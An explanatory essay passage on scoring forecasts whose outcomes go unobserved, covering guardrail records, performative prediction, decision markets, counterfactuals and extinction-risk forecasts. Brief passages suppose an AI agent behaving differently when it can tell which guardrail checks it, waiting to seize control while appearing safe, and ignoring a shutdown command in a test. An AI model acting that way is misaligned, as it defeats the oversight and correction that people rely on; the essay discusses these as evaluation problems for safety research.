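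Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of bail. People find out whether a defendant returns to court only if the judge releases the defendant, and judges don't release people at random.

D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls the problem from work on small loans. Repayment data showed whether an AI system was right when it would have refused a loan that a human officer had approved, but there was no such data for loans that the system would have approved and the officer had refused. Suppose the system would approve 700 applicants, of whom the officers approved 600 and refused 100. If 30 of the 600 defaulted, the system's default rate would be between 4%, if all the other 100 repaid, and 19%, if none did.

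The same applies to replacing one guardrail with another. The record from the old guardrail can show how a stricter one would have done, because it contains the outcome of every action the stricter one would allow. It has no outcomes for the extra actions a more permissive guardrail would allow.

This is less serious for safety than it may seem. If an estimate is far too high, the guardrail blocks a harmless action, and the system becomes less useful. If an estimate is far too low, the guardrail allows the action and the mistake can enter the record, but only after the harm has happened. The missing outcomes matter most when people want to raise the limit. A developer whose customers complain about needless blocking can't tell from the record whether actions with an estimated risk between 1% and 5% would have been safe.

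Reweighting the record doesn't solve this. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections for biased samples often fail here, even when the data include everything that influenced the decisions. A guardrail with a fixed limit is an extreme case, because it blocks every case past the limit and so leaves no outcomes there to record. Human judges may act on things that nobody wrote down, such as a defendant's manner, but they also disagree with one another, so a lenient judge's record includes outcomes for some defendants whom a stricter judge would have kept in jail. D'Amour writes that Lakkaraju and colleagues use this by comparing an algorithm with the decision maker who releases the most people.

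A randomised trial can recover some of the missing information without approving anyone the officers would refuse. D'Amour explains how, following a 2025 paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues. Suppose a lender randomly divides 2,000 applicants into two equal groups. Officers working alone approve 700 in one group, of whom 665 repay. Officers with AI advice approve 750 in the other, of whom 720 repay. Because the groups are random, about the same number in each would repay if given a loan. So although nobody knows how many of the refused applicants would have repaid, the officers with AI advice wrongly refused about 55 fewer people. They also approved five fewer people who defaulted.

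Developers could compare two guardrails this way. The trial would show which one blocks fewer harmless actions, but not how many harmless actions either one blocks. The comparison also requires that the outcome depend only on whether an action goes ahead, not on which guardrail made the decision or what happened to other actions. That is plausible for small loans, but an AI agent that could tell which guardrail was checking it might behave differently under each.

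### Questions about the system's own answers

A forecast can change what it predicts. If a trusted system announces that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Researchers call this performative prediction. A forecaster can then be right either by predicting the world well or by pushing it towards the prediction. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup.

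To avoid rewarding the second way, Fornasiere and colleagues would train the Predictor only on questions that fix its answer in advance. These take the form "What would be the probability of *Y* if you were to output *q*?", for various values of *q*. The Predictor then cannot make itself right by choosing its output.

Bengio and colleagues add that the Predictor must treat such an output as an intervention, which may change its predictions about the future but not its conclusions about the past. If customers hear that a good forecaster gave the bank a 90% chance of failing, they may reasonably suspect that the forecaster found a problem in the accounts. But if an engineer sets the output to 90% by hand, the number is no evidence about the accounts and can affect the bank only through the customers' reaction. A Predictor that confused these cases would treat its own announcement as evidence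 that the bank was already in trouble.

LawZero writes that predicting the effects of the Predictor's outputs "poses no special problem", because they are just more causal chains to model. Fornasiere and colleagues call accurate evaluation of questions about these effects an open problem. The two statements are compatible, since a model can represent the effects of an output even if no one can check that it does so correctly. The system announces only one value of *q*, so at most one of the many answers can resolve.

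The system also has to choose what to announce. Bengio and colleagues want a forecast that remains correct after people have reacted to it:

*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(output = *q*)),

where *Q* is the Predictor's estimate. Suppose the bank's chance of failure is 10% plus half of whatever the system announces. The consistent forecast is 20%, because 10% plus half of 20% is 20%. Sometimes no forecast is consistent. If drivers stay at home whenever the system gives a traffic jam at least a 50% chance, and otherwise all set out, every announcement will be wrong. Bengio and colleagues would then accept a forecast with as small a mismatch as possible. Where several forecasts are consistent, they would let the surrounding software choose by explicit, audited criteria, such as a lower predicted risk of harm.

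Calibration can't help with that choice. In one of their examples, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and its chance of going up equals the probability the system announces, as long as that probability is between 25% and 75%. Over 1,000 steps, the number rises by about 500 if the system always announces 75%, and falls by about 500 if it always announces 25%. Both sets of forecasts are perfectly calibrated, although they lead to opposite results.

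Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up toy situations in which an output affects what happens, and adding the results to the training data. Researchers can try every output many times and compare the outcomes, which creates overlap for questions about toy situations. To apply the record to a bank, someone would have to argue that the Predictor has also learned how frightened customers behave.

### Leaving some decisions to chance

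In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed using called-off bets to make decisions. In a decision market, experts forecast the outcome of each possible action, the decision maker picks the action with the best forecast, and the markets for the other actions are void. Chen, Kash and colleagues show in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* how this can reward dishonesty.

In their example, a manager will hire one of two developers, A or B. The market gives A a 60% chance of finishing the project on time and B an 80% chance. An expert believes the true figures are 70% and 80%. If the expert honestly raises A to 70%, the manager still hires B, the market for A is void and the expert earns nothing. If the expert also pushes B down to 65%, the manager hires A and the expert gets paid for improving the forecast about A. The expert loses no money on the false forecast about B, because B isn't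 hired and that forecast is never scored.

Chen and colleagues credit Othman and Sandholm with first formalising this problem. Othman and Sandholm proved that if the decision maker always picks the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule can make experts in such a market report honestly in every case. The remedy that Chen and colleagues propose is to choose at random, giving every action some chance, and to divide each score by the chance of the action taken. If action *a* has a chance *d*ₐ and the expert expects a score of *s*ₐ for the forecast about it, the total expected score is

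sum of *d*ₐ × (*s*ₐ / *d*ₐ) = sum of *s*ₐ.

The chances cancel out, so the expert can't gain by influencing the decision. Random audits use the same weighting.

Suppose the market pays $10,000 times the improvement in the Brier score, and the manager hires the developer with the worse forecast 10% of the time.

| The expert's expected payment | Honest report | Pretending that B has a 65% chance |
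|---|---|---|
| The manager always hires the developer with the better forecast | $0 | $100 |
| The manager hires the other one 10% of the time, and scores are divided by the chance | $100 | −$125 |

With randomisation, the expert expects to earn $100 for improving the forecast about A either way, but now also expects to lose $225 for lying about B.

Chen and colleagues prove that a scoring rule can make honesty every expert's single best choice only if every action has some chance of being taken. If two experts disagree only about an action that the manager will never take, any given report earns them both the same expected payment, so honesty can't be the single best choice for both. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) adds that experts don't need to know the exact chances, as long as they trust that none is zero.

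Scientist AI's training is supposed to exclude rewards for the effects of its answers, so the Predictor should have less incentive to lie than the expert does. But whatever the forecaster's motives, randomising would also provide some of the outcomes missing from a guardrail's record of blocked actions. If the guardrail let through a random 1% of 10,000 actions it would otherwise block, with an estimated risk of 5%, about 100 of the questions would resolve. That would be enough to measure the average risk to within about 4 percentage points, though about five of the actions would cause harm if the estimate is right.

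The method has drawbacks even when the possible harm is small. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that the decision maker must sometimes take an action that looks worse, and that giving such actions only a tiny chance makes the payments vary wildly. If the largest payment for an action is $1,000 before it is divided by the action's probability, and the budget is $50,000, the action needs a chance of at least 2%. Chen and colleagues also doubt that a real manager would follow the random number generator, because a manager who can see that one developer is faster will want to hire that developer.

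Nobody should randomly let through actions that could be catastrophic. Suppose a guardrail blocks 1,000 actions a year, each with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and lets each one through with a chance of one in 10,000. After ten years, its owners can expect to have learned the outcome of one action, at about a 10% risk of catastrophe. Making release ten times less likely cuts the risk over that period about tenfold, but raises the expected wait for one outcome to a hundred years. At any release rate, each outcome learned carries a 10% risk of catastrophe on average. A promise to randomise also wouldn't be credible, because responsible staff would step in if the random number generator selected such an action. Experts who expect this know the action has no real chance of being let through, so they lose their incentive to be honest about it.

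### Conditions with no chance of coming about

*P*(*Y* | *X*) is the probability that both *X* and *Y* happen, divided by the probability of *X*. If *X* has a probability of zero, the conditional probability is undefined because it would require dividing by zero. Bengio and colleagues accordingly define their posterior only where the condition and the data together have a positive prior probability. A called-off bet on an impossible condition is always refunded, so its price makes no difference. Likewise, a world model could answer 1% or 99% without affecting its score.

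An interventional question can still have an answer even if its condition never comes about. A causal model can set *X* to true and calculate what follows, as an engineer can calculate the load on a dam if it were twice as high. A guardrail can therefore estimate the effect of releasing an answer it is certain to withhold. The accuracy of that estimate depends entirely on whether the model has the right mechanisms.

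In practice, a guardrail might fail and release an answer it should have withheld, so the chance of release is rarely exactly zero. But the few outcomes people see this way could be misleading. Suppose that out of every million dangerous answers, the system releases one because of a random glitch and three because an attacker broke in. Harm follows 30% of the glitches and 90% of the attacks. The chance of harm given a release is then 75%, while the chance if the operators released a typical answer would be close to 30%. As with the mask mandates, the conditional probability reflects why the condition came about.

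A record can therefore cover conditional questions well, partly or not at all, depending on how often the condition comes about and why.

| Condition | Illustrative chance | Questions needed for about 100 scores | Do the scores test what happens if somebody brings the condition about? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government imposes a mask mandate | 50% | 200 | Only after correcting for severity and any other common cause |
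| A strong earthquake strikes near a dam | 1% | 10,000 | Yes, fairly well |
| A guardrail randomly allows a blocked action whose possible harm is small | 1% | 10,000 | Yes, by design |
| A guardrail releases a dangerous answer because of a fault or an attack | 4 in a million | 25 million | No, because attacks distort the result |
| A guardrail releases an answer that its rule makes it withhold, with no fault or attack | 0 | No number is enough | There are no scores |

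People can still check parts of an estimate when the system itself prevents the condition from coming about. In the toxin example, the 30% might come from a 60% chance that the user tries the steps, a 55% chance that they work and a 90% chance that the user then poisons someone. Researchers could measure how often people follow harmless recipes and test the world model's forecasts about whether harmless reactions work, which would give some evidence for the first two numbers. But people who ask how to make soap may differ from people who ask how to make a toxin, and records of soap-making don't show how many people who ask about a toxin would use it.

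## Counterfactual questions about what did not happen

When a guardrail blocks an AI agent's request to delete a folder of old files, the owner may want to know whether the deletion would have caused harm. This question is counterfactual because it is about a particular event that did not happen.

"Do deletions like this one cause harm?" is a different question about a class of cases, and a trial on similar folders could answer it. "Will deleting the folder tomorrow cause harm?" is a forecast, and it resolves if somebody deletes the folder tomorrow. The result may not settle whether deleting the folder yesterday would have caused harm, because a program that needed one of the files yesterday may have finished by tomorrow.

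A precise counterfactual keeps everything about the moment the same except the action. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) puts this in terms of a causal model. The background conditions and the other mechanisms stay as they were, so anything the action couldn't have affected keeps its actual value. If the server was overloaded when the guardrail blocked the deletion, it is overloaded in the imagined case too. The owner wants to know

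*P*(harm if allowed | blocked, and no harm followed).

A counterfactual probability is conditioned on how the particular case turned out, unlike the interventional probability *P*(*Y* | do(*X*)). The outcome matters because a server that was unharmed yesterday may be sturdier than most.

### One outcome per case

Statisticians give each case two potential outcomes, here what happens if the guardrail allows the action and what happens if it blocks it. The difference between them is the effect of allowing the action. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same case, so nobody can observe the effect. In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. One of his examples is a fourth grader who spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one. A test at the end of the year gives the child's score under that programme,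 but nobody can observe the score the child would have got under the other.

Holland describes two ways around the problem. One is to assume that things stay the same unless somebody changes them. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on is confident that it would otherwise have stayed off, but less so if the light has been flickering all evening. The other is to settle for an average effect. If a school assigns children to the two programmes at random, the difference in average scores estimates that effect, but it doesn't reveal the effect on any one child. Holland warns that both depend on assumptions that people usually can't test.

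### What a perfect experiment leaves open

Suppose researchers randomly allow or block millions of similar actions whose possible harm is small. Harm follows 50% of the allowed actions and 30% of the blocked ones. Blocking can also lead to harm, for example when the blocked action was a deletion that would have freed space on a full disk. With so many cases, chance error is negligible, so allowing an action raises the risk of harm by 20 percentage points on average.

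The share of actions that cause harm only if allowed could still be anything from 20% to 50%. Each action belongs to one of the four types in the table. The first two types must add up to 50%, because they are the ones that end in harm if allowed. The first and third must add up to 30%.

| Type of action | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm either way | 30% | 15% | 0% |
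| Harm only if allowed | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| Harm only if blocked | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| No harm either way | 50% | 35% | 20% |
| **Chance that a harmlessly blocked action would have caused harm if allowed** | **29%** | **50%** | **71%** |

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general limits. If *p* is the rate of harm when people allow the action and *q* is the rate when they block it, then

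max(0, *p* − *q*) ≤ share harmed only if allowed ≤ min(*p*, 1 − *q*).

They prove that no analysis of the same data can narrow these limits without further assumptions.

The last row of the table answers the owner's question. An action that was blocked without harm must be of the second or fourth type. In the low case, 20 out of every 70 such actions would have caused harm, and in the high case, 50 out of 70. All three columns predict the same experimental results, so a larger experiment wouldn't show which one is correct. One world model could answer 29% and another 71%, and both could still be right on every question about what happens when people allow or block such actions.

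The range is wide only because harm is common after blocking. In LawZero's toxin example, suppose again that the chance of harm is 30% if the system releases the answer and 1% if it withholds it. If the system withholds the answer and no harm follows, the chance that releasing it would have led to harm is between 29.3% and 30.3%. If harm were impossible without release, the range would shrink to a single number. Even then, nobody could find out whether this particular user would have poisoned someone.

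### What would narrow the range

The range also shrinks to a single number if we assume monotonicity, which here means that allowing an action never prevents harm. The third type of action then doesn't exist, so the low case is the right one. The experiment can't confirm this assumption, because its results fit all three cases equally well. It could refute the assumption only if harm were more common overall after blocking than after allowing.

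We can learn more from records of what people chose for themselves. Suppose well-informed engineers decide which actions of the same kind to allow, and harm follows in only 10% of cases. Actions that would end in harm whether allowed or blocked therefore make up at most 10%. This means at least 40% would end in harm only if allowed, and at least 20% only if blocked, so monotonicity does not hold.

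Such records can occasionally settle a single case. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over Mr. A, who chose to take a drug and died. In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it. Among patients who choose for themselves, half take the drug, and 2 in 1,000 of them die, compared with 28 in 1,000 of those who don't take it. Deaths among those who don't take it therefore come to 14 per 1,000 patients overall, which is as many as we would expect from the trial if nobody took the drug. So everyone who chose the drug would have survived without it, including Mr. A, which means the drug killed him.

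Tian and Pearl say they made up these numbers. For Mr. B, who avoided the drug and survived, the same data show only that the chance it would have killed him is between 0.2% and 3.1%. A guardrail with a fixed limit provides no records of this kind above the limit.

*Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'* (Kuroki and Cai, 2012) shows that describing the cases in more detail can also narrow the range. Suppose half of the actions are deletions, which lead to harm 90% of the time if allowed and 10% if blocked. The other half are security updates, which lead to harm 10% of the time if allowed and 50% if blocked. The overall rates are still 50% and 30%, but the share of actions that lead to harm only if allowed is now between 40% and 50%. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) similarly narrows the range by using partial knowledge of which variables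 affect which.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal models, suggests testing a counterfactual by repeating the case. In *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference* (2000), he considers someone who took an aspirin and whose headache went away, and asks whether it would have gone away anyway. He treats the answer as a prediction about the person's next headache. If aspirin cured the first one, people with this experience should benefit from aspirin more often than average in future, which researchers can check.

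The owner could do something similar with 100 randomly chosen actions that the guardrail blocked last week without harm. Allowing them now should lead to about 29 harms in the low case and 71 in the high case. But this works only if whatever made an action harmful last week still does. If harm depends on which program is running at that moment, the new trial would give about 50 harms in either case, and the owner would learn nothing about last week. Pearl says people can in principle test whether conditions are stable, but such a test also has to use other occasions.

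### Whether there is an answer to find

The range from 29% to 71% depends on the assumption that each action has a definite type, so that a specific number of blocked actions would have caused harm even if nobody can count them. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether there are facts about what would have happened.

According to Robert Stalnaker, a coin that nobody tossed either would have landed heads if tossed or would not have. David Lewis held that "it would have landed heads" and "it would not have landed heads" can both be false. Alan Hájek's *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* summarises their shared view that "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true if C holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours where A is true. Stalnaker assumed that one such world is the most similar, while Lewis allowed ties. A world where the coin lands heads seems just as similar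 to ours as one where it lands tails.

It is hard to say what could make it true that Stalnaker's coin would have landed heads. Stalnaker replied that every way of breaking the tie makes either "it would have landed heads" or "it would have landed tails" true, so one of them holds even though it is indeterminate which. On Lewis's view, "it would have landed heads" is definitely false, so it seems its probability should be zero, but most people would say 50%. Hájek (2014) reports in *Probabilities of Counterfactuals and Counterfactual Probabilities* that the philosopher Dorothy Edgington takes confidence in any kind of conditional to be a conditional probability. The 50% is then the probability of heads supposing the coin is tossed, which doesn't require a fact about how it would have landed.

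Hájek's *Most Counterfactuals are False* goes further than Lewis. According to a 2007 post on the blog *Knowability*, he argues that if something might not have happened, it is false that it would have happened, and that even a tiny chance of it not happening means it might not have. On this view, "If the operators had kept the gates shut, the flood would have overtopped the dam" is false if there was a one-in-a-billion chance that the gates would have burst first. Since almost everything involves some such chance, he concludes that most ordinary counterfactuals are false.

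Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, replies that there may be basic, unobservable facts about what would have happened that make some of these statements true. Hájek rejects this view in *Contra counterfactism*. Whoever is right, no one can score a forecast against unobservable facts. A world model can avoid Hájek's argument by making a claim about chance instead. "If the action had gone ahead, there would have been a 20% chance of harm" can be true even though harm might not have followed.

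### Dawid's objection and a compromise

The statistician Philip Dawid thinks that science can do without counterfactuals. In *Causal inference without counterfactuals* (2000), he objects that nobody can observe them, and that a study's conclusions may depend on assumptions about them that nobody can check. His example in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World* (2004) is a headache, which people can time with aspirin or without it, but no conceivable measurement gives the difference for the same headache. Two theories can agree on everything observable and still disagree about that difference, just as the low and high cases do. Dawid would instead compare how long headaches last when people take aspirin with how long they last when people don't. That comparison is testable, and it is enough to decide whether to take an aspirin.

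Pearl replies that this rule would also exclude much of ordinary science. Ohm's law gives the voltage that would have been across a resistor at a current nobody applied, and physicists test the law by applying other currents. He adds that a counterfactual conclusion that matters must affect some decision, so people can judge it by whether such decisions turn out well. If it affects no decision, a mistaken assumption behind it does no harm.

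This reply is convincing for resistors and recurring headaches, where the same conditions arise again, but less so for a blocked action that will never recur. The answer might determine whether the agent's developer pays compensation for needless blocking, but nothing that happened afterward would show whether it was right.

*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) proposes a compromise between Pearl and Dawid. Pearl assumes that any randomness in a causal model comes from hidden details that determine the outcome. Beckers agrees with Dawid that such details don't always exist at the level of description people use. For example, nobody has decided exactly how "inflation" or "civil war" corresponds to microscopic facts. But Beckers keeps counterfactuals. If the model already includes every cause, what happened under the option somebody took provides no further evidence about the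 option they didn't take.

This makes the two potential outcomes independent, as in the middle case of the table. The chance that the blocked action would have caused harm is then 50%, the same as for the whole class. However, it is hard to know whether the model includes every cause. Suppose some servers are so fragile that they fail whether or not the guardrail blocks the action. A server that survived is probably not one of them, so 50% would be too high. Beckers acknowledges that complete models are hard to find in practice, and suggests that they are most realistic for systems people have built, such as computer programs.

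### What a forecast could be calibrated to

Suppose a world model gives a 50% chance of harm for each of 1,000 actions that the guardrail blocked without harm. If there is a fact about whether each action would have caused harm, between about 290 and 710 of them would have. The model is calibrated if the number is close to 500, but nobody can count them. If there is no such fact, the number doesn't exist, and the model is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated. Nobody can compute a Brier score in either case, because it requires an observed outcome of 0 or 1 for each action.

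More data wouldn't solve this for LawZero's Predictor. Suppose its prior gives equal weight to the low and high cases. Every result of the experiment is equally likely in both, so the weights are still equal after a billion results, and the posterior for a harmlessly blocked action is 50%. If the prior had given 90% to the low case, the posterior would stay at 33%. The Predictor could match either posterior exactly. The experiment limits the answer to between 29% and 71%, and the prior determines where in that range it falls.

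People can still score the matching question about a class of actions by randomly allowing some similar actions when little harm is at stake. The results apply to the blocked action only to the extent that it is typical of the class. Dawid argues that people can test probabilities only in large groups anyway. But when rain forecasts for ten cities are tested together, each has an outcome that goes into the average, whereas blocking an action prevents it from having an outcome to include.

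### Tests in which a computer has the missing answer

Researchers cannot observe the outcome of an event that did not happen, so they test counterfactual reasoning in language models by asking about artificial worlds that they can run again. In *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), the world is a short computer program, and running it gives the correct answer.

Suppose a program adds a hidden number to its input if the input is above 3, and otherwise multiplies the input by the hidden number. Given 5, it returned 7. What would it have returned given 2? To answer this counterfactual question, the model first has to work out from the actual result that the hidden number was 2. It then changes the input to 2 and follows the program again to get 4. If the question had stated the hidden number, the model could skip the first step, and the question would be merely interventional.

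The first step made a large difference. Reasoning models such as o4-mini answered nearly all the interventional questions about code correctly but fewer than half of the counterfactual ones. On programs with loops, most models without special training in reasoning scored below 10% on counterfactual questions, though they could score over 70% on interventional ones. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so the scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

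*Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) uses synthetic data instead of code. The model sees a series of input-output pairs and has to predict what one of the outputs would have been with a different input. If the rule is to double the input and add some noise, an input of 3 that gave 7 must have had noise of 1, so an input of 5 would have given 11. The researchers know the correct answer because they can keep the noise the same. They suggest that this kind of reasoning could one day serve as a guardrail for AI.

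Such tests can show that a model reasons correctly once it knows the mechanism or has seen enough examples to infer it. In the real case, the owner may not know the mechanism, and there may be no hidden number that determines the answer. A saved copy of the server would bring the owner closer to an answer, because they could restore it and allow the deletion, much as players replay a simulated world in the forked games discussed later. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) notes that counterfactual outcomes are unobservable by definition, and checks a model's consistency instead.

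### When the class is enough

The rates of 50% and 30% are enough for an owner to decide whether to keep blocking deletions, as long as future deletions resemble past ones. The owner doesn't need to know what would have happened yesterday without the block.

Using counterfactuals for such decisions can even make things worse. Suppose that 50% of patients with some disease die without a treatment and 30% die with it. The treatment saves a net 20 lives per 100 patients, but in the most extreme case consistent with these rates, it saves 50 people and kills 30 others. A doctor who assumes the extreme case, and counts a death caused by treatment as twice as bad as a death from the disease, would weigh a harm of 60 against a benefit of 50 and withhold the treatment. Twenty more patients in every 100 would then die. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) concludes that decision rules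 based on counterfactuals will in general lead to more deaths than rules based on the overall rates. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call Pearl's approach to treatment decisions "dangerously misguided".

The single case matters more when people are assigning blame. If the guardrail allows an action and harm follows, a court may ask whether the harm would have happened anyway. With rates of 50% and 30%, the chance that blocking the action would have prevented the harm is between 40% and 100%, so the court can't tell whether the guardrail's decision more likely than not caused it. According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often required that the exposure more than double the risk. They show that this standard is cautious, because a doubled risk guarantees a chance of at least 50% if nothing else distorts the comparison. In the toxin example,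 if the system released the answer and someone was poisoned, the chance that the release made the difference would be at least 97%, assuming the rates of 30% and 1% were right and the case was typical.

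## Questions about catastrophes that nobody would be left to score

Unlike the harm from a blocked action, human extinction could happen, but people can score forecasts of it only if it doesn't. In that case, whoever gave extinction the lowest probability gets the best score.

Suppose extinction has a true chance of 10% this century, and imagine 1,000 possible worlds that all start out like ours. Humanity dies out in 100 of them. Every world has one forecaster who says 10% and one who says 0%.

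| Average Brier score | Forecaster who says 10% | Forecaster who says 0% |
|---|---|---|
| If someone could score all 1,000 worlds | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| In the 900 worlds with survivors | 0.01 | 0.00 |

A forecaster who reports the true risk has a better average score over all the worlds than one who understates it, but a worse score in every world where someone survives to do the scoring. Survivors always give a forecast of *p* a score of *p*², where lower is better, so 1% beats 10% and 0.1% beats 1%, whatever the true risk.

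Reweighting the scores we have can't make up for the missing ones, because worlds where humanity goes extinct have no chance of producing a score. We can calculate what each missing score would be. A forecast of a 10% chance of extinction, for example, would get a Brier score of 0.81 in every such world. But we don't know what share of worlds go extinct, and that share is the risk being forecast.

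Money paid in advance could still give people a reason to be honest. Leaving interest aside, someone who puts the risk at 10% should be willing to take $92 now and promise to repay $100 at the end of the century if humanity survives, because the expected repayment is $90. Someone who puts it at 1% expects to repay $99 and should refuse. Whether someone accepts therefore shows what they believe, but the outcome doesn't show who is right, because anyone who took the money and is around to repay it loses $8 regardless of what the risk was.

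### Which catastrophes leave someone to keep score

Lesser catastrophes leave survivors, but they may not still have the forecasts. The table is based on invented probabilities that a "yes" outcome would be scored, and on the assumption that every "no" outcome would be.

| Grade | What happens | Chance that a yes gets scored | Best-scoring forecast if the true chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Nobody is left | 0 | 0% |
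| Collapse | People survive, but the organisations that keep forecasts do not | 5% | 0.6% |
| Mass death | A tenth of humanity dies, and the organisations recover | 80% | 8.2% |
| Serious incident | Hundreds of people die in one country | 99% | 9.9% |
| Near miss | An operator stops a failure in time | 50% | About 5% |

In this example, overlap starts small, with collapse, and the scores are close to fair only for mass death and serious incidents. Near misses are harder to count because companies may hide them and operators may not notice them, so some would be wrongly recorded as "no."

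Even if the scores at one grade are fair, we may not learn much from them about the next. Forecasters could be very good at predicting industrial accidents and have no idea how likely extinction is.

### When small events inform large ones

Small events are most useful as evidence about large ones when both have the same causes. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of asteroids in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how frequency falls as energy rises, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts larger than any on record. They also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and destroy agriculture worldwide.

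An extrapolation like this can be very inaccurate if the pattern changes beyond the data. Suppose some hazard has caused 1,000 events with more than 10 deaths, 100 with more than 100 and ten with more than 1,000. Events become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths. Continuing the pattern gives 0.00001 events with more than a billion deaths over the same period. If events instead became only five times rarer with each tenfold increase above 1,000 deaths, the figure would be 64 times higher, and the existing data would look the same.

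The blogger titotal writes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that there have been enough terrorist attacks to draw a trend line, but too few deaths from AI to do the same. Extrapolating from those few deaths would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but the estimate would reflect current AI rather than the future systems that people worry about.

A large AI catastrophe might also differ in kind from a small one. An agent that meant to seize control would have a reason to behave well until it could succeed, so we would expect years without incidents whether an agent was safe or waiting for its chance. Small incidents may be better evidence about other kinds of failure. If an agent ignores a shutdown command in a test because it puts finishing its task first, the same fault could matter in a power station. LawZero's assumption of shared mechanisms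 would justify using the test as evidence about the power station, but someone would have to show that the fault is the same in both.

### What survival shows

Natural hazards have a much longer record, but some researchers think it is biased because nobody can find a fatal event in their own past. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) gives the example of a volcanic eruption so large that humanity has only a 10% chance of surviving it. If the chance of such an eruption in a given period is 50%, then out of 1,000 worlds, 500 have an eruption, and people survive in 50 of those. People are therefore alive in 550 worlds, and they find an eruption in their past in only 50 of them, or 9%, so the true chance is 5.5 times as high as their record suggests.

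Ćirković and colleagues use the term "anthropic shadow" for the histories that nobody could observe. They conclude that past frequencies deserve no confidence for events certain to kill everyone. They apply this to an argument that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have hit the Earth and Moon at higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without destroying either. They point out that nobody would be here to notice if cosmic rays had destroyed the Earth.

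Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this argument leaves out one piece of evidence, that people survived at all. Survivors would find few eruptions in their past even if eruptions were common, but if eruptions were common, there would probably be no survivors.

| Evidence | Chance of an eruption that it favours | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| People lasted ten periods | One in eleven | 168 to 1 |
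| Given that they lasted, there was one eruption | One in two | 4.3 to 1 |
| Both together | One in eleven | 39 to 1 |

If a coin lands heads once in ten tosses, that result favours a one-in-eleven chance of heads over a one-in-two chance by the same 39 to 1. Thomas concludes that, given enough periods, people can estimate the risk from the observed frequency, as they would with a coin.

Thomas also imagines a Martian, Jill, who studies the Earth's rocks and finds evidence of the same eruptions as Jack, who lives on Earth. Unlike Jack, Jill could have found a dead planet, but Thomas argues that they should give the same estimate of how often eruptions happen because they have the same evidence.

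Whether there is an anthropic shadow depends partly on how people should reason about which observer they are, and philosophers disagree about that. Commenters on Rose's post (2024), also called *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, worked out that a shadow could arise under some unusual rules, such as one that compares people only with others at the same stage of their civilisation's history.

The dispute sometimes makes little practical difference. One worry about colliders is that they could trigger vacuum decay, a sudden change in the state of empty space that would destroy every planet it reached. Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid the anthropic shadow by using how late the Earth formed, and estimated that such events happen on average at most once in 2.5 billion years. Thomas's simpler method gives at most once in 4.5 billion years.

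If Thomas is right, survival is evidence of a low risk, and that evidence is stronger the longer the danger has existed. At a natural extinction rate of 7 in 100,000 a year, humanity would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting the 200,000 years it has. Capable AI agents have existed for only a few years. Even if they posed a 1% risk of extinction every year, humanity would have a 95% chance of surviving the first five.

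The survivors' scores are misleading. Someone who began the century thinking the true risk was equally likely to be 0% or 10% should, if no catastrophe happens, end it only 53% confident in 0%, yet a forecaster who said 0% would get a perfect Brier score.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Because survival provides so little evidence about AI, researchers have turned to people's judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 169 superforecasters and experts. According to a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, participants went through four stages, refining their forecasts and reasons in teams. They could win prizes for good explanations. For questions about years after 2030, the organisers rewarded them for predicting one another's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring.

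The summary and Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* give these medians.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, so survivors could probably score most catastrophes as yes. Judging by the medians, both groups thought most AI catastrophes would not cause extinction.

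Under the tournament's rule, extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained, so there could still be a few survivors. Ćirković and colleagues mention that the Toba eruption, 74,000 years ago, may have cut humanity to about 1,000 people. If so, the eruption would have counted as extinction, even though the survivors' descendants eventually worked out what had happened.

Experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other, and few changed their minds. The question format may also have affected their estimates. According to a comment on the announcement, members of the public in one survey gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as one in a million, than when asked for percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the organisers, but that it was probably smaller among the tournament's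 participants.

The experts who took part may not have been typical either. According to other comments, 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Concern about extinction is common in that movement.

### Whether the better forecasters were more worried

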